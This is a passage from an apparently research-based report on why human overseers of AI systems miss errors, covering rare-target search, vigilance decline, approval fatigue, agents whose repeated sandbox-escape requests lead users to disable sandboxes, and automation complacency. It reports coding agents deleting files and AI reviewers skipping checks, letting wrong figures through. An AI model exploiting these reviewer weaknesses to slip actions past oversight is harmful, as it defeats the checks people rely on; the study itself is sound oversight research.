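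People answer "nothing there" faster when targets are rare. Eye-tracking research reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* shows that they also look directly at fewer objects. Wolfe and Van Wert tested whether people simply rush whichever answer is usually right by putting a target in 98 percent of bags. People did not speed up their "target present" answers, although these were now nearly always right. They took much longer over the rare "absent" answers and made more false alarms.

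Another theory was that people see the rare target but press the usual key out of habit. An experiment in 2007 seemed to support this, because the effect disappeared when participants could correct their last answer. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that other researchers failed to replicate the finding. It is therefore doubtful that an undo button would help overseers catch more AI errors.

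Pooled sensitivity hardly changes, even though stopping a search early might be expected to lower it. The likely reason is that someone who examines fewer objects also has fewer chances to mistake a harmless one for a target. Hits and false alarms then fall together, which looks much like a higher criterion in the data.

People differ greatly in how long they search before giving up. Peltier and Becker had 141 students look for a letter T among 24 similar shapes, with a T present on 10 percent of trials. Students who searched longer before answering "absent" scored much better (correlation 0.79). In an earlier study they cite, 3 of 40 people found none of the rare targets and 8 found all of them. Chance exaggerates such extremes when each person sees few targets, but a team's average miss rate could still hide one or two reviewers who catch very little.

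### Feedback and widening categories

In some experiments, rarity has the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked people to pick out blue dots, threatening faces or unethical research proposals, and then made these rarer. People began to call purple dots blue, neutral faces threatening and innocuous proposals unethical, even when the researchers warned them about the effect and paid them to resist it. This widening of a category, known as prevalence-induced concept change, tends to reduce misses and increase false alarms.

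Feedback explains much of the contradiction. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people single dots on a scale from purple to blue. Half the dots came from the blue end in the first 200 trials, but only 10 percent in the next 400. Once blue became rare, people called fewer dots blue when they were told after each answer whether it was right, and more dots blue when they got no feedback. The researchers found a similar pattern with rounded and bumpy shapes, although people who had done the feedback version first did not widen the category afterwards.

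Suppose someone mislabels 16 percent of blue dots and 16 percent of purple ones, and gets feedback on their mistakes. In 100 trials with 50 blue dots, they learn of an average of 8 misses (blue dots called purple) and 8 false alarms (purple dots called blue). With only 10 blue dots, they learn of fewer than 2 misses and more than 14 false alarms on average, so saying "blue" less often seems sensible. Someone who gets no feedback notices only that they are saying "blue" less than before. They may conclude that they have become too strict and relax their definition of blue.

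In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, feedback after every trial enlarged the criterion shift in visual search by 0.97 standard deviations, though the interval is wide (0.08 to 1.86). Summaries after each block of trials made no reliable difference, but all the evidence for this came from one publication. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compared searches in which 80 and 20 percent of trials had a target. With feedback, people missed more of the rarer targets. A separate group without feedback did not miss more of them, but made more false alarms.

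These results may not be reassuring about AI oversight, even though overseers also seldom learn what they missed. The people in the no-feedback experiments usually didn't know how common targets were. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) reviews earlier work and concludes that people who know targets are rare show the low-prevalence effect even without feedback. Most overseers know that the system is usually right, either from experience or because its developer has told them.

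Overseers are also more likely to hear about their false alarms than their misses. A developer who refuses a harmless command soon finds out, because the agent cannot finish its task, but one who approves a command that quietly exposes private data may not find out for months, or ever. If the explanation above is right, this imbalance should raise the threshold. This is an inference, because these experiments gave people either full feedback or none, and Lyu and colleagues (2021) leave incomplete and delayed feedback to future research.

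The ordinary low-prevalence effect is therefore the safer assumption for most AI oversight. Widening is more plausible where the standard is vague and the reviewer doesn't know the base rate, as when a bank asks someone new to look for "unfair" loan refusals. According to the blood-cell paper, widening is strongest for judgements without a clear standard, and weaker or absent in tasks such as matching faces.

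### Radiologists and airport screeners

The best test of whether experts resist this effect took place in a hospital. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3 to about 1 percent. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer.

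The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The false alarm rate was 20 percent in the clinic and 27 percent in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would have reduced misses there. But readers may also take more care when they know they are being scored. The published rates imply that c rose from about −0.3 in the laboratory to 0.2 in the clinic, while d′ fell from about 1.8 to 1.4. With so few cases, the fall in d′ could be chance, but it could also reflect less thorough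 reading in the clinic, in addition to a stricter criterion.

Other professionals show similar effects. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, lists newly trained airport screeners and cytologists who read cervical cancer tests, and suggests that rarity causes perhaps half of the misses in breast screening. In the blood-cell study by Lyu and colleagues, experts showed a smaller effect than novices when both groups received feedback, and both showed little or none without it. Nakashima and colleagues, in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013), found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because their task was easy. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, expertise made no reliable difference to the effect. Hiring experts may raise d′, but an operator should not count on it to remove the effect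 of rarity.

### From luggage to AI output

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with pictures, whereas AI overseers often check text, code or sequences of actions. Anthropic's test of approval prompts is more direct evidence. Most testers let through the one dangerous command in a session of otherwise routine work. That result is consistent with the low-prevalence effect, but no comparison group saw dangerous commands often, so the test cannot show how much of the failure was due to rarity.

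In a video surveillance simulation reported in FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), participants missed about 45 percent of threats when only two occurred in two hours. Watching several camera feeds is more like following an agent's actions than searching a still image is, but the length of the watch may have contributed to the misses as much as the rarity of the threats.

The case for expecting the effect in text and code is that both thresholds depend on what people expect to find, and a reader has to decide what counts as a fault and when to stop just as a searcher does. Its size is harder to carry over. A rough adjustment is possible if rarity changes only c, since the rise in c can then be worked out from the two miss rates:

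| Task | Base rates compared | Miss rates | Implied rise in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers searching for tools | 50% and 1% | 7% and 30% | 0.95 |
| Volunteers searching for guns and knives | 50% and 2% | 20% and 40% | 0.59 |
| Radiologists searching for cancer | 50% and about 1% | 12% and 30% | 0.65 |

Suppose an operator tests a reviewer on outputs of which half are faulty, and the reviewer misses 5 percent of the faults. Shifts of this size would raise the miss rate to roughly 15 to 25 percent when only 1 or 2 percent of outputs are faulty. That range is a better guess than 5 percent, but it does not replace measuring misses at the real base rate.

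Serious AI errors may be much rarer than 1 percent, and there is less research on rates that low. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets on 2 to 5 percent of trials. They found that each extra percentage point of difference in prevalence between the low- and high-prevalence conditions added 0.054 to the criterion shift. If that linear relationship held at lower rates, a fall from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would hardly matter, because it is less than one percentage point. But when errors are already rare, the ideal threshold rises by a constant amount with every tenfold fall in the base rate.

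Data from a smartphone game called Airport Scanner favour the second pattern. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2013) and found a logarithmic relationship between how often an item appeared and how often players spotted it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, and nobody's safety depended on the game. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that the miss rate levels off once items appear less than 1 percent of the time.

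The game also suggests that the rarity of each kind of error matters, in addition to the overall base rate. Mitroff points out that cancer may appear in about 1 in 100 mammograms, while a particular sign of it is ten times rarer. Similarly, 2 percent of an AI system's reports might contain some error, but only one in 5,000 might contain an invented legal precedent. A reviewer who regularly catches arithmetic slips could still be poor at catching invented precedents. Madhavan and colleagues add that real screeners face threats unlike those they trained on, whereas volunteers in the 2005 experiment knew what they were looking for. AI overseers, like real screeners, often face errors unlike those they trained on.

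Base rates can also change, for instance when a developer updates the system. In the blood-cell study, 12 novices first worked with feedback while abnormal cells fell from 50 to 20 percent of the images. They then began a new block without feedback, with half the cells abnormal again. Their criterion stayed high, at around 0.9, for all 120 images at that level. Reviewers used to a reliable system might likewise keep missing errors at the old rate after an update makes errors common.

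A shifting threshold distorts the trend for someone who reviews a monthly sample to track quality. If errors fell from 10 percent of outputs to 1 percent, and the reviewer missed them at the rates in the 2005 experiment, the errors found would fall from 8.4 percent of outputs to 0.7 percent, so a tenfold improvement would look twelvefold. If the reviewer instead widened the category of errors as they became rare, they would flag more sound outputs, and the system would seem to have improved less than it had.

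## Allowing for time on task and review load

A miss rate measured at the right base rate can still be too low if the test was short. People who watch for rare events detect fewer of them as the watch goes on, even when the events stay equally common. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. The number of items a person has already reviewed can also matter, and is easy to confuse with the time they have spent reviewing.

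### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the National Research Council's book *Workload Transition*, the operators were highly trained and motivated, yet they missed more submarines as a watch went on.

Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory task, which Shalev (2022) describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. People watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face, one step per second, and had to report when it skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, so about 99 of every 100 movements were normal.

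In a two-hour session, detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, then declined more gradually over the remaining 90 minutes. Performance recovered fully when people rested for 30 minutes between two 30-minute work periods.

In another version, a telephone message after an hour encouraged people to try harder, and detection rose sharply. The interruption may have helped more than the encouragement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review about 75 years of research in *The vigilance decrement* and report that a telephone call could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Telling people in advance when to be on high alert did not help either. Reminders to stay vigilant are therefore unlikely to help much.

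Later research found a similar curve. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that the decline for stationary signals was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. The decline was larger for moving signals, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes.

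Teichner also complained that researchers often averaged detections over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the steepest part of the decline, and rarely measured how well people detected the signal before the watch began. An operator who compares a reviewer's second hour with their fourth could likewise miss the early drop and conclude that performance doesn't decline.

Detection can decline much sooner on harder tasks. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe a task in which people watch a stream of images and report any that stay on screen slightly longer than the rest, and detection drops within three minutes.

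### Sensitivity, criterion or lapses

People may detect fewer signals because they have become worse at telling signals from everything else, which would lower d′, because they demand more evidence, which would raise c, or because they have lapses in which they are not attending at all.

Researchers have disagreed about why detection declines with time on task since they first applied signal detection theory to the problem. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity in people watching for pauses in a moving clock hand. In 1979 Parasuraman proposed a way to reconcile such results. He concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, such as the usual loudness of a tone. In his own experiment with sounds, 30 a minute was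 fast enough to have this effect, but 15 was not. The criterion appeared to become stricter in every condition.

Some studies in the 1970s found a loss of sensitivity, but only of about 20 percent. A loss of that size, such as a fall in d′ from 2 to 1.6, would raise the miss rate of a reviewer with a neutral threshold from 16 to 21 percent.

See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that losses of sensitivity were much more widespread than Parasuraman's rule predicted. Sensitivity fell in most conditions between the first and last periods of a watch, and the average fall was 0.71, in units of the random variation in the scores. In the review of AI output, items usually arrive slowly, consist of words or numbers, and have to be compared with a remembered standard. Only 3 of the 138 conditions combined those features. Their average fall was 0.78,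 but three conditions are too few to rely on.

Some of the apparent loss may also come from the way researchers calculate d′. According to Klein and Feltmate, Thomson and colleagues pointed out that people in vigilance experiments make very few false alarms. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 4 becomes stricter, so that misses rise from 10 to 20 percent and false alarms fall from 0.3 to 0.1 percent. In a test with 100 sound outputs, the reviewer will most likely make no false alarms before or after the change. Only the drop in hits is then visible, so the calculated d′ falls by 0.44 even though the reviewer's true sensitivity has not changed.

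To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals. For one group, they included decoys, words for animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms. When the researchers compared only the targets with the decoys, the criterion still rose over time but sensitivity did not fall. Klein and Feltmate accept that a low false-alarm rate can create a spurious loss of sensitivity. But they object that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the earlier literature, and they consider it unwarranted to conclude that no vigilance task produces a real loss of sensitivity.

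McCarley and Yamani separated the three possibilities better by varying the strength of the signal and comparing the curve of detection rate against signal strength early and late in the watch. If people become less sensitive, the curve flattens. If they demand more evidence before responding, it shifts toward stronger signals. If they have more lapses, the top of the curve drops, because they miss even the strongest signals. McCarley and Yamani found evidence of all three.

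Later work supports only two of them, a stricter criterion and lapses. When other researchers applied the method to a large existing dataset, they found evidence of lapses rather than a loss of sensitivity. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that only a stricter criterion and lapses held up in later studies using this method. This is the most likely account for now, but the studies used simple laboratory tasks, and a fast stream of difficult items might still reduce sensitivity.

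Lapses matter for oversight because they affect obvious errors as well as subtle ones. Operators who argue that nobody could overlook a certain kind of error usually assume that the reviewer is paying attention. Suppose a reviewer, when attentive, misses 2 percent of obvious errors and 50 percent of subtle ones. If the reviewer stops paying attention for a tenth of the items and lets them through, the miss rates rise to about 12 percent and 55 percent.

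### Depleted resources or boredom

One explanation of the decline is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) classes such accounts as theories of resource depletion, or cognitive overload. Another explanation is that watching is boring, so attention drifts. A more demanding task should make the decline steeper if depletion is the cause, but shallower if boredom is the cause, because the task would be less boring.

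The evidence for the depletion account is mixed. Detection declines more when events come faster, as the account predicts. In a study by Jerison, detection began to decline from the first signal when people monitored three displays at once. But Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline. Mackworth's telephone call is also hard to explain by depletion, since being told to work harder does not give someone a rest.

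Loeb and colleagues found that extra mental demand helps only up to a rather low level, beyond which performance worsens and the decline returns. This may explain part of the conflict, though Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will cover all the findings. Giving reviewers extra duties to keep them interested is therefore risky unless the operator checks how their miss rate changes.

A third explanation, based on expectations, overlaps with the low-prevalence effect. People may begin a watch expecting more signals than they get, then raise their criterion for reporting one as they learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 studies that strongly supports this idea. The experiments probably encouraged this shift, because researchers generally gave people a short practice period with far more signals than the real session, as Teichner noted.

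An overseer who already knows that errors are rare may have a high criterion for flagging them from the first minute. Their detection rate would then start lower than that of Mackworth's volunteers but fall less over time. An operator who adjusts a test result for rarity and then adds a full correction for time on task may therefore count the same shift in criterion twice.

### Tasks with little decline

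Performance declines more over time in some tasks than in others. In the experiments by Adams and colleagues, people's performance declined little, though they missed a fair number of signals throughout. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and their performance then stayed stable for the whole session. That result is encouraging for a reviewer who looks for one familiar pattern, but less so for one who must judge whether an argument or a piece of code is right.

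The most relevant exception is for signals that stay in view. In a 1971 review of the research, Broadbent concluded that detections of such signals do not decline with time. Mackworth's pointer skipped a step and moved on, whereas a loan file or a proposed code change stays on the screen until the reviewer deals with it. Mackworth's results may therefore exaggerate how much such a reviewer's detections decline. They apply more directly to someone who watches an AI agent's actions scroll past and must press a stop button in time.

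But a reviewer who sets their own pace can read less of each item as the day goes on, and may miss a fault because they stop before reaching it.

### The number of requests

Someone who reviews 40 commands in an hour has the same load as someone who reviews 40 over a working day, but spends much less time on the task. The number of items matters even when the time is fixed. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people detect a smaller share of signals when events come faster, even if the proportion of events that are signals stays the same. In those experiments, however, the equipment set the pace, while a developer can usually leave an approval prompt waiting.

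Approval fatigue is the growing tendency to approve requests without reading them after handling many routine ones. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it depends on how many requests a person has handled and could build up over weeks of short sessions. Tiredness isn't always the cause, since a developer who approves the 200th request unread may instead have learned from the previous 199 to trust the agent.

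In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports about coding agents misusing files on users' computers. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and come mostly from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. In 158 reports, the agent had done confirmed harm, such as deleting a home directory. The others demonstrated a possible attack or described a weakness.

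In 105 of the 290 reports, the way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to the problem. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often by switching on what programmers call "YOLO mode". Zhong and colleagues say that users accept this risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt did not contain enough information for the user to make an informed decision. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file may contain any instructions. At least six reports fall into both groups.

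These figures can't be used as miss rates, because people report disasters more often than uneventful sessions and nobody knows how many sessions the 290 reports came from. The reports also don't establish that fatigue led all 80 users to approve automatically, since some may have wanted the agent to work faster from the start. They do show that heavy review load can weaken an oversight guarantee in two ways. A user who clicks through prompts raises the miss rate, *m*, while one who switches them off reduces coverage, *q*, possibly to zero. A guarantee based on how carefully people read prompts would not account for users who switch them off.

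Approval prompts can also weaken other safeguards. Some agents run commands in a sandbox, which restricts the files they can reach. When a command fails there, they ask to run it outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests like these lead users to disable the sandbox altogether.

### When more review lets more danger through

If reviewers get worse with every request, sending them more of an agent's actions could make the system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this possibility. In the model, an automated guard gives each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the guard escalates the rest to a human reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on how many reviews they have done:

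r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the position of the review in the sequence and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer is perfectly reliable through review number C. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20 percent, where it stays. With a capacity of 25, the 50th review is 25 past the limit, so the reviewer's reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25, or 50 percent. Reliability reaches 20 percent at the 65th review.

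Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 11 of them dangerous, and the guard escalates 50, including 10 of the dangerous ones. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 misses 13 percent of them on average, or 1.3. The eleventh runs automatically, so about 2.3 dangerous actions get through. If the guard escalates all 100 actions, the reviewer sees all 11 dangerous ones, but the average miss rate rises to 44 percent and about 4.9 get through. The additional 50 requests include only one dangerous action, and reviewing them leaves the reviewer with less attention for the other ten.

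Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, with risk scores from simple rules and a language model. Turan had labelled 83 of the actions as dangerous enough to need approval or to be blocked outright. The simulation gave these results for three capacities:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
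|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the best policy lets through about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions, while full escalation lets through about 47. Escalating too little is also harmful, because the guard's mistakes then go unreviewed.

Turan acknowledges that this is a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve. Nobody measured the capacity of 25 or the loss of two points per review on real people. The result depends on these assumptions, since a reviewer with a capacity of 125 would catch everything under full escalation. It also depends on the order of the actions. If the dangerous ones had been evenly spread, the formula would give about 52 percent at full escalation instead of 57.

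The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer never misses anything. Anthropic's test makes this implausible, since most testers approved the planted command. If a fresh reviewer catches only half of the dangerous actions, and fatigue reduces that rate in the same proportions, the best share to escalate stays the same. The gap between the two policies, however, shrinks from 15 percentage points to about 7.

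The formula also assumes that the reviewer never recovers. It treats 125 requests in an hour the same as 125 in a month, although Mackworth's volunteers recovered after half an hour's rest. Two thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, far more than most reviewers would see. With fewer dangerous actions, a larger share of the reviewer's attention would go to harmless requests, so the case for escalating selectively could be stronger, provided the guard could tell harmless requests from dangerous ones.

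Turan also had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Turan reports that they agreed only moderately about which actions were risky, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figure shows that a model's judgements vary with its instructions, and it is at best a rough guide to how much human reviewers would disagree.

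The general argument still holds despite these objections, because it depends only on reviewers becoming somewhat less reliable as their load grows. Escalating more requests does harm when it makes reviewers miss more dangerous actions among the requests they would have seen anyway than they catch among the added ones. But an operator cannot tell where that point lies without a measured curve of reliability against load. As of June 2026, Turan knew of no such curve for people reviewing the actions of AI agents.

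An operator who wants to measure the effects of time on task and review load separately has to vary the pace of work, because the two otherwise rise together. Comparing the 50th request after one hour with the 50th after four hours would show the effect of time, and comparing the 20th and the 100th request at the same hour would show the effect of load. Until an operator has made these comparisons, an oversight guarantee should state how long reviewers work and how many requests they handle, and should cover only the conditions that were tested. In Turan's model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would get a perfect score in a test of 25 requests and miss half of the dangerous ones by the 50th.

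## Allowing for trust in a system that is usually right

A rested reviewer with a short queue may still check a system less than its failures warrant because it has nearly always been right. Researchers call this automation complacency. It is easy to confuse with the low-prevalence effect, since a system that is usually right also produces few errors to find. The best-known experiment on complacency separated the two by keeping the average number of failures the same and varying how consistent the system was.

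### Steady and changeable automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation in two experiments. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) used the design with 24 people and describe it in more detail in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*.

Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, and pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level. A computer handled a third task, watching four gauges for pointers that strayed from the middle. Pointers strayed sixteen times in every ten-minute block. The computer corrected most of them and lit a red warning light. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

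For one group, the computer's reliability stayed constant, catching 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half of these people and 9 of the 16 for the rest. For the other group, its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. In both groups, the computer therefore missed an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block, which people had to find themselves.

In the first block, the groups did not differ significantly. In every later block, people with the steady computer caught significantly fewer of its failures. After the fourth block, people with the changeable computer were catching more than 80 percent, while the steady group still caught few. When the computer stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes, the steady group improved but did not catch up.

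Rarity can't explain this gap, because the average number of failures was the same. Within the steady group, people who had seven failures to find in each block did not do significantly better than people who had two, which surprised the researchers. But the experiment split 24 people four ways, so it could have detected only a large difference.

The effect also depended on people having other tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. A developer who approves an agent's commands while writing something else is more like the people with three tasks, and a full-time reviewer is more like the people with one. If an operator tests reviewers who have nothing else to do, the measured miss rate may therefore be too low for people who oversee a system between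 other duties.

Even the better computer in these experiments failed to detect one malfunction in eight, which is a high rate for a system that people come to trust. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to such a system by including only one failure in a half-hour session. People with several tasks were worse at detecting it, and more of them missed it late in the session than early. Because each person had only one failure to find, the experiment shows how many people missed it but not how often any one person would miss such failures.

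### Complacency and automation bias

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey compared complacency with automation bias, the tendency to follow a recommendation despite evidence against it. Researchers had mostly studied complacency in people who monitor a system, and automation bias in people who receive advice from one. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices, and argued that they arise largely from how people divide their attention.

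The difference between complacency and automation bias matters when investigating why a reviewer missed an error. Suppose an AI system recommends refusing a loan because it misread the applicant's income. A reviewer who approves the refusal without opening the file has been complacent. A reviewer who opens the file, sees a payslip that contradicts the system, and still approves the refusal shows automation bias. A log of opened files would reveal the complacent reviewer but not the biased one. Neither term fits a reviewer who reads everything attentively and finds nothing wrong.

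### When it makes sense not to check

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove that anyone was complacent. The best way to monitor a very reliable system is to look at it only occasionally, and someone who looks occasionally will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often people should have looked and then show that they looked less often. The flight-simulation experiments recorded how many failures people detected but not how often they looked.

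The details of the simulation give this objection some force, since ignoring the gauges may have been sensible. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, although they also required them to supervise the computer. If nobody noticed a stray pointer, it was reset after ten seconds anyway.

But trusting the computer should have been about as sensible for both groups, since they faced the same number of failures on average. Parasuraman and colleagues also found no significant differences between the groups in tracking or fuel management. People whose computer varied in reliability therefore caught many more failures without doing measurably worse at their other tasks, so people whose computer was steady could probably have done the same.

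Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, shows how to calculate when checking is worthwhile. Suppose a full check of a draft takes 27 minutes and finds any error, and an error that escapes costs 600 minutes to sort out later. If a share *p* of drafts contain an error, a check saves 600*p* minutes on average. Checking everything therefore pays only when

*p* > 27/600 = 4.5%

If 2 percent of drafts are wrong, 1,000 drafts contain 20 errors, which lead to 12,000 minutes of lost time if nobody checks. Checking all the drafts would take 27,000 minutes. If the only options are to check every draft or none, the best choice is to check none and miss every error.

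Checking is less worthwhile if the reviewer sometimes misses errors. With a miss rate of *m*, each check removes only a share 1 − *m* of the expected cost, so the threshold rises to 27/(600 × (1 − *m*)). A reviewer who misses half the errors should check everything only if more than 9 percent of drafts are wrong.

Reviewers can also check part of a draft. Lijo models this by assuming that the time needed to find an error follows an exponential distribution with a mean of κ minutes. If repairing an error costs R minutes and letting it escape costs C_M, the ideal checking time is

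*t* = κ × ln(*p*/*p*₀), where *p*₀ = κ/(C_M − R)

If the error rate is below *p*₀, the reviewer should ideally not check at all. With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and C_M at 600, *p*₀ is about 0.85 percent. If 10 percent of drafts are wrong, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each and will miss 8.5 percent of the errors. If 1 percent are wrong, the reviewer should spend less than a minute on each and will miss 85 percent. In both cases, errors escape in 0.85 percent of drafts, so the more accurate system saves time but is no safer. The reviewer's miss rate is ten times higher with the more accurate system, even though the reviewer is not complacent.

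Moray and Inagaki's objection may therefore clear the reviewer of blame, but it does not strengthen the oversight guarantee. If a reviewer sensibly checks nothing, the guarantee can be no better than the system's own error rate. The calculation also counts everyone's time. A reviewer who spends the 27 minutes but not the 600 minutes has a reason to stop checking well before stopping is best for the organisation.

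### The cost of a wrong belief about reliability

An ideal checking time is useful only if the reviewer knows the error rate. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks the system is ten times as reliable as it is saves about 12 minutes per draft, but dealing with the extra errors turns that into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. (This assumes the true error rate is high enough that the reviewer still does some checking.) A reviewer who thinks the system is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about 7 minutes, so when the error rate is uncertain, it is better to trust the system too little than too much.

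Justifying trust also takes evidence. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 4.5 percent of drafts are wrong, someone has to check about 67 of them and find no errors. A reviewer who has stopped checking no longer collects that evidence, so an update that makes the system worse could go unnoticed.

Lijo tested these ideas on AI reviewers, so the results are not evidence about people. The reviewers, sessions of Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short briefs containing nine figures from companies' financial filings. A reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and the instructions counted each lookup as a loss of 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 600. When the instructions gave the true error rate as 2 percent, three quarters of the reviewers checked nothing. At 10 percent or more, all of them checked every line.

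Lijo then gave the reviewers 40 drafts, of which 12 contained a wrong figure. Reviewers given the true error rate of 30 percent let none of the wrong figures through. When the instructions put the rate at 3 percent, 29 of the 40 reviewers looked up nothing, and 9 of the 12 wrong figures got through. A warning to treat the stated record as unverified made little difference, and 7 still got through. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the model wrote that the 3 percent was unverified and then checked nothing.

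Every reviewer that looked up a line exposing a wrong figure corrected it, so reviewers missed errors only when they didn't look. The model was largely doing the arithmetic in its instructions, and a person might be more cautious or might not do any arithmetic. But the test shows how much harm a false belief about reliability can do even when the reviewer can recognise the errors.

### Physicians whose AI stopped working

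People can be slow to notice that a system no longer deserves their trust. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The paper calls them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

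Participants read that the system had been 96 percent accurate in validation. But the researchers had edited its recommendations so that 90 percent were right in the first block of ten sounds, 60 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and none in the last. In the last block, they also showed a picture of the sound that did not match the recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

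Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants rejected 58 percent of the wrong recommendations there and missed 42 percent. Random guessing would have given 50 percent accuracy, and someone who realised that the system was always wrong could have scored 100 percent by answering the opposite.

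Half the participants classified each sound on their own before they saw the recommendation. Their unassisted accuracy did not change significantly over the four blocks, so tiredness or harder recordings are unlikely to explain the fall. From the second block on, these physicians were less accurate with the system's help than without it. Committing to an answer first, a technique known as cognitive forcing, did not improve accuracy overall.

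The participants did not trust the system blindly at the start. In the first block, they were less accurate than the system, which was right 90 percent of the time, so they must have rejected between about 10 and 21 percent of its correct recommendations. The human check made the results worse than the system's own while the system worked well, and it caught too few of the errors when the system worked badly.

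Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. The average trust rating fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Participants also became less confident in their unassisted answers, although those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people may have doubted their own judgement before they doubted the system.

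*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found a similar gap between judging an answer and judging its source. Participants who received no feedback were less easily persuaded by false claims, but no more sceptical of the assistant that made them. One explanation the paper offers is that they were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

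Errors could be easier or harder to catch in a clinic than in the short heart-sound experiment. Physicians would know more about the patient, which should help. But they would also be busier, and might have months of good experience with the system instead of one sentence about its validation. A real malfunction would rarely make every output wrong, so it would probably be harder to notice. Relying on the people who handle individual cases to report that a system has deteriorated would be risky. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to do this, because they can track results over many patients.

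### Help that changes which errors people make

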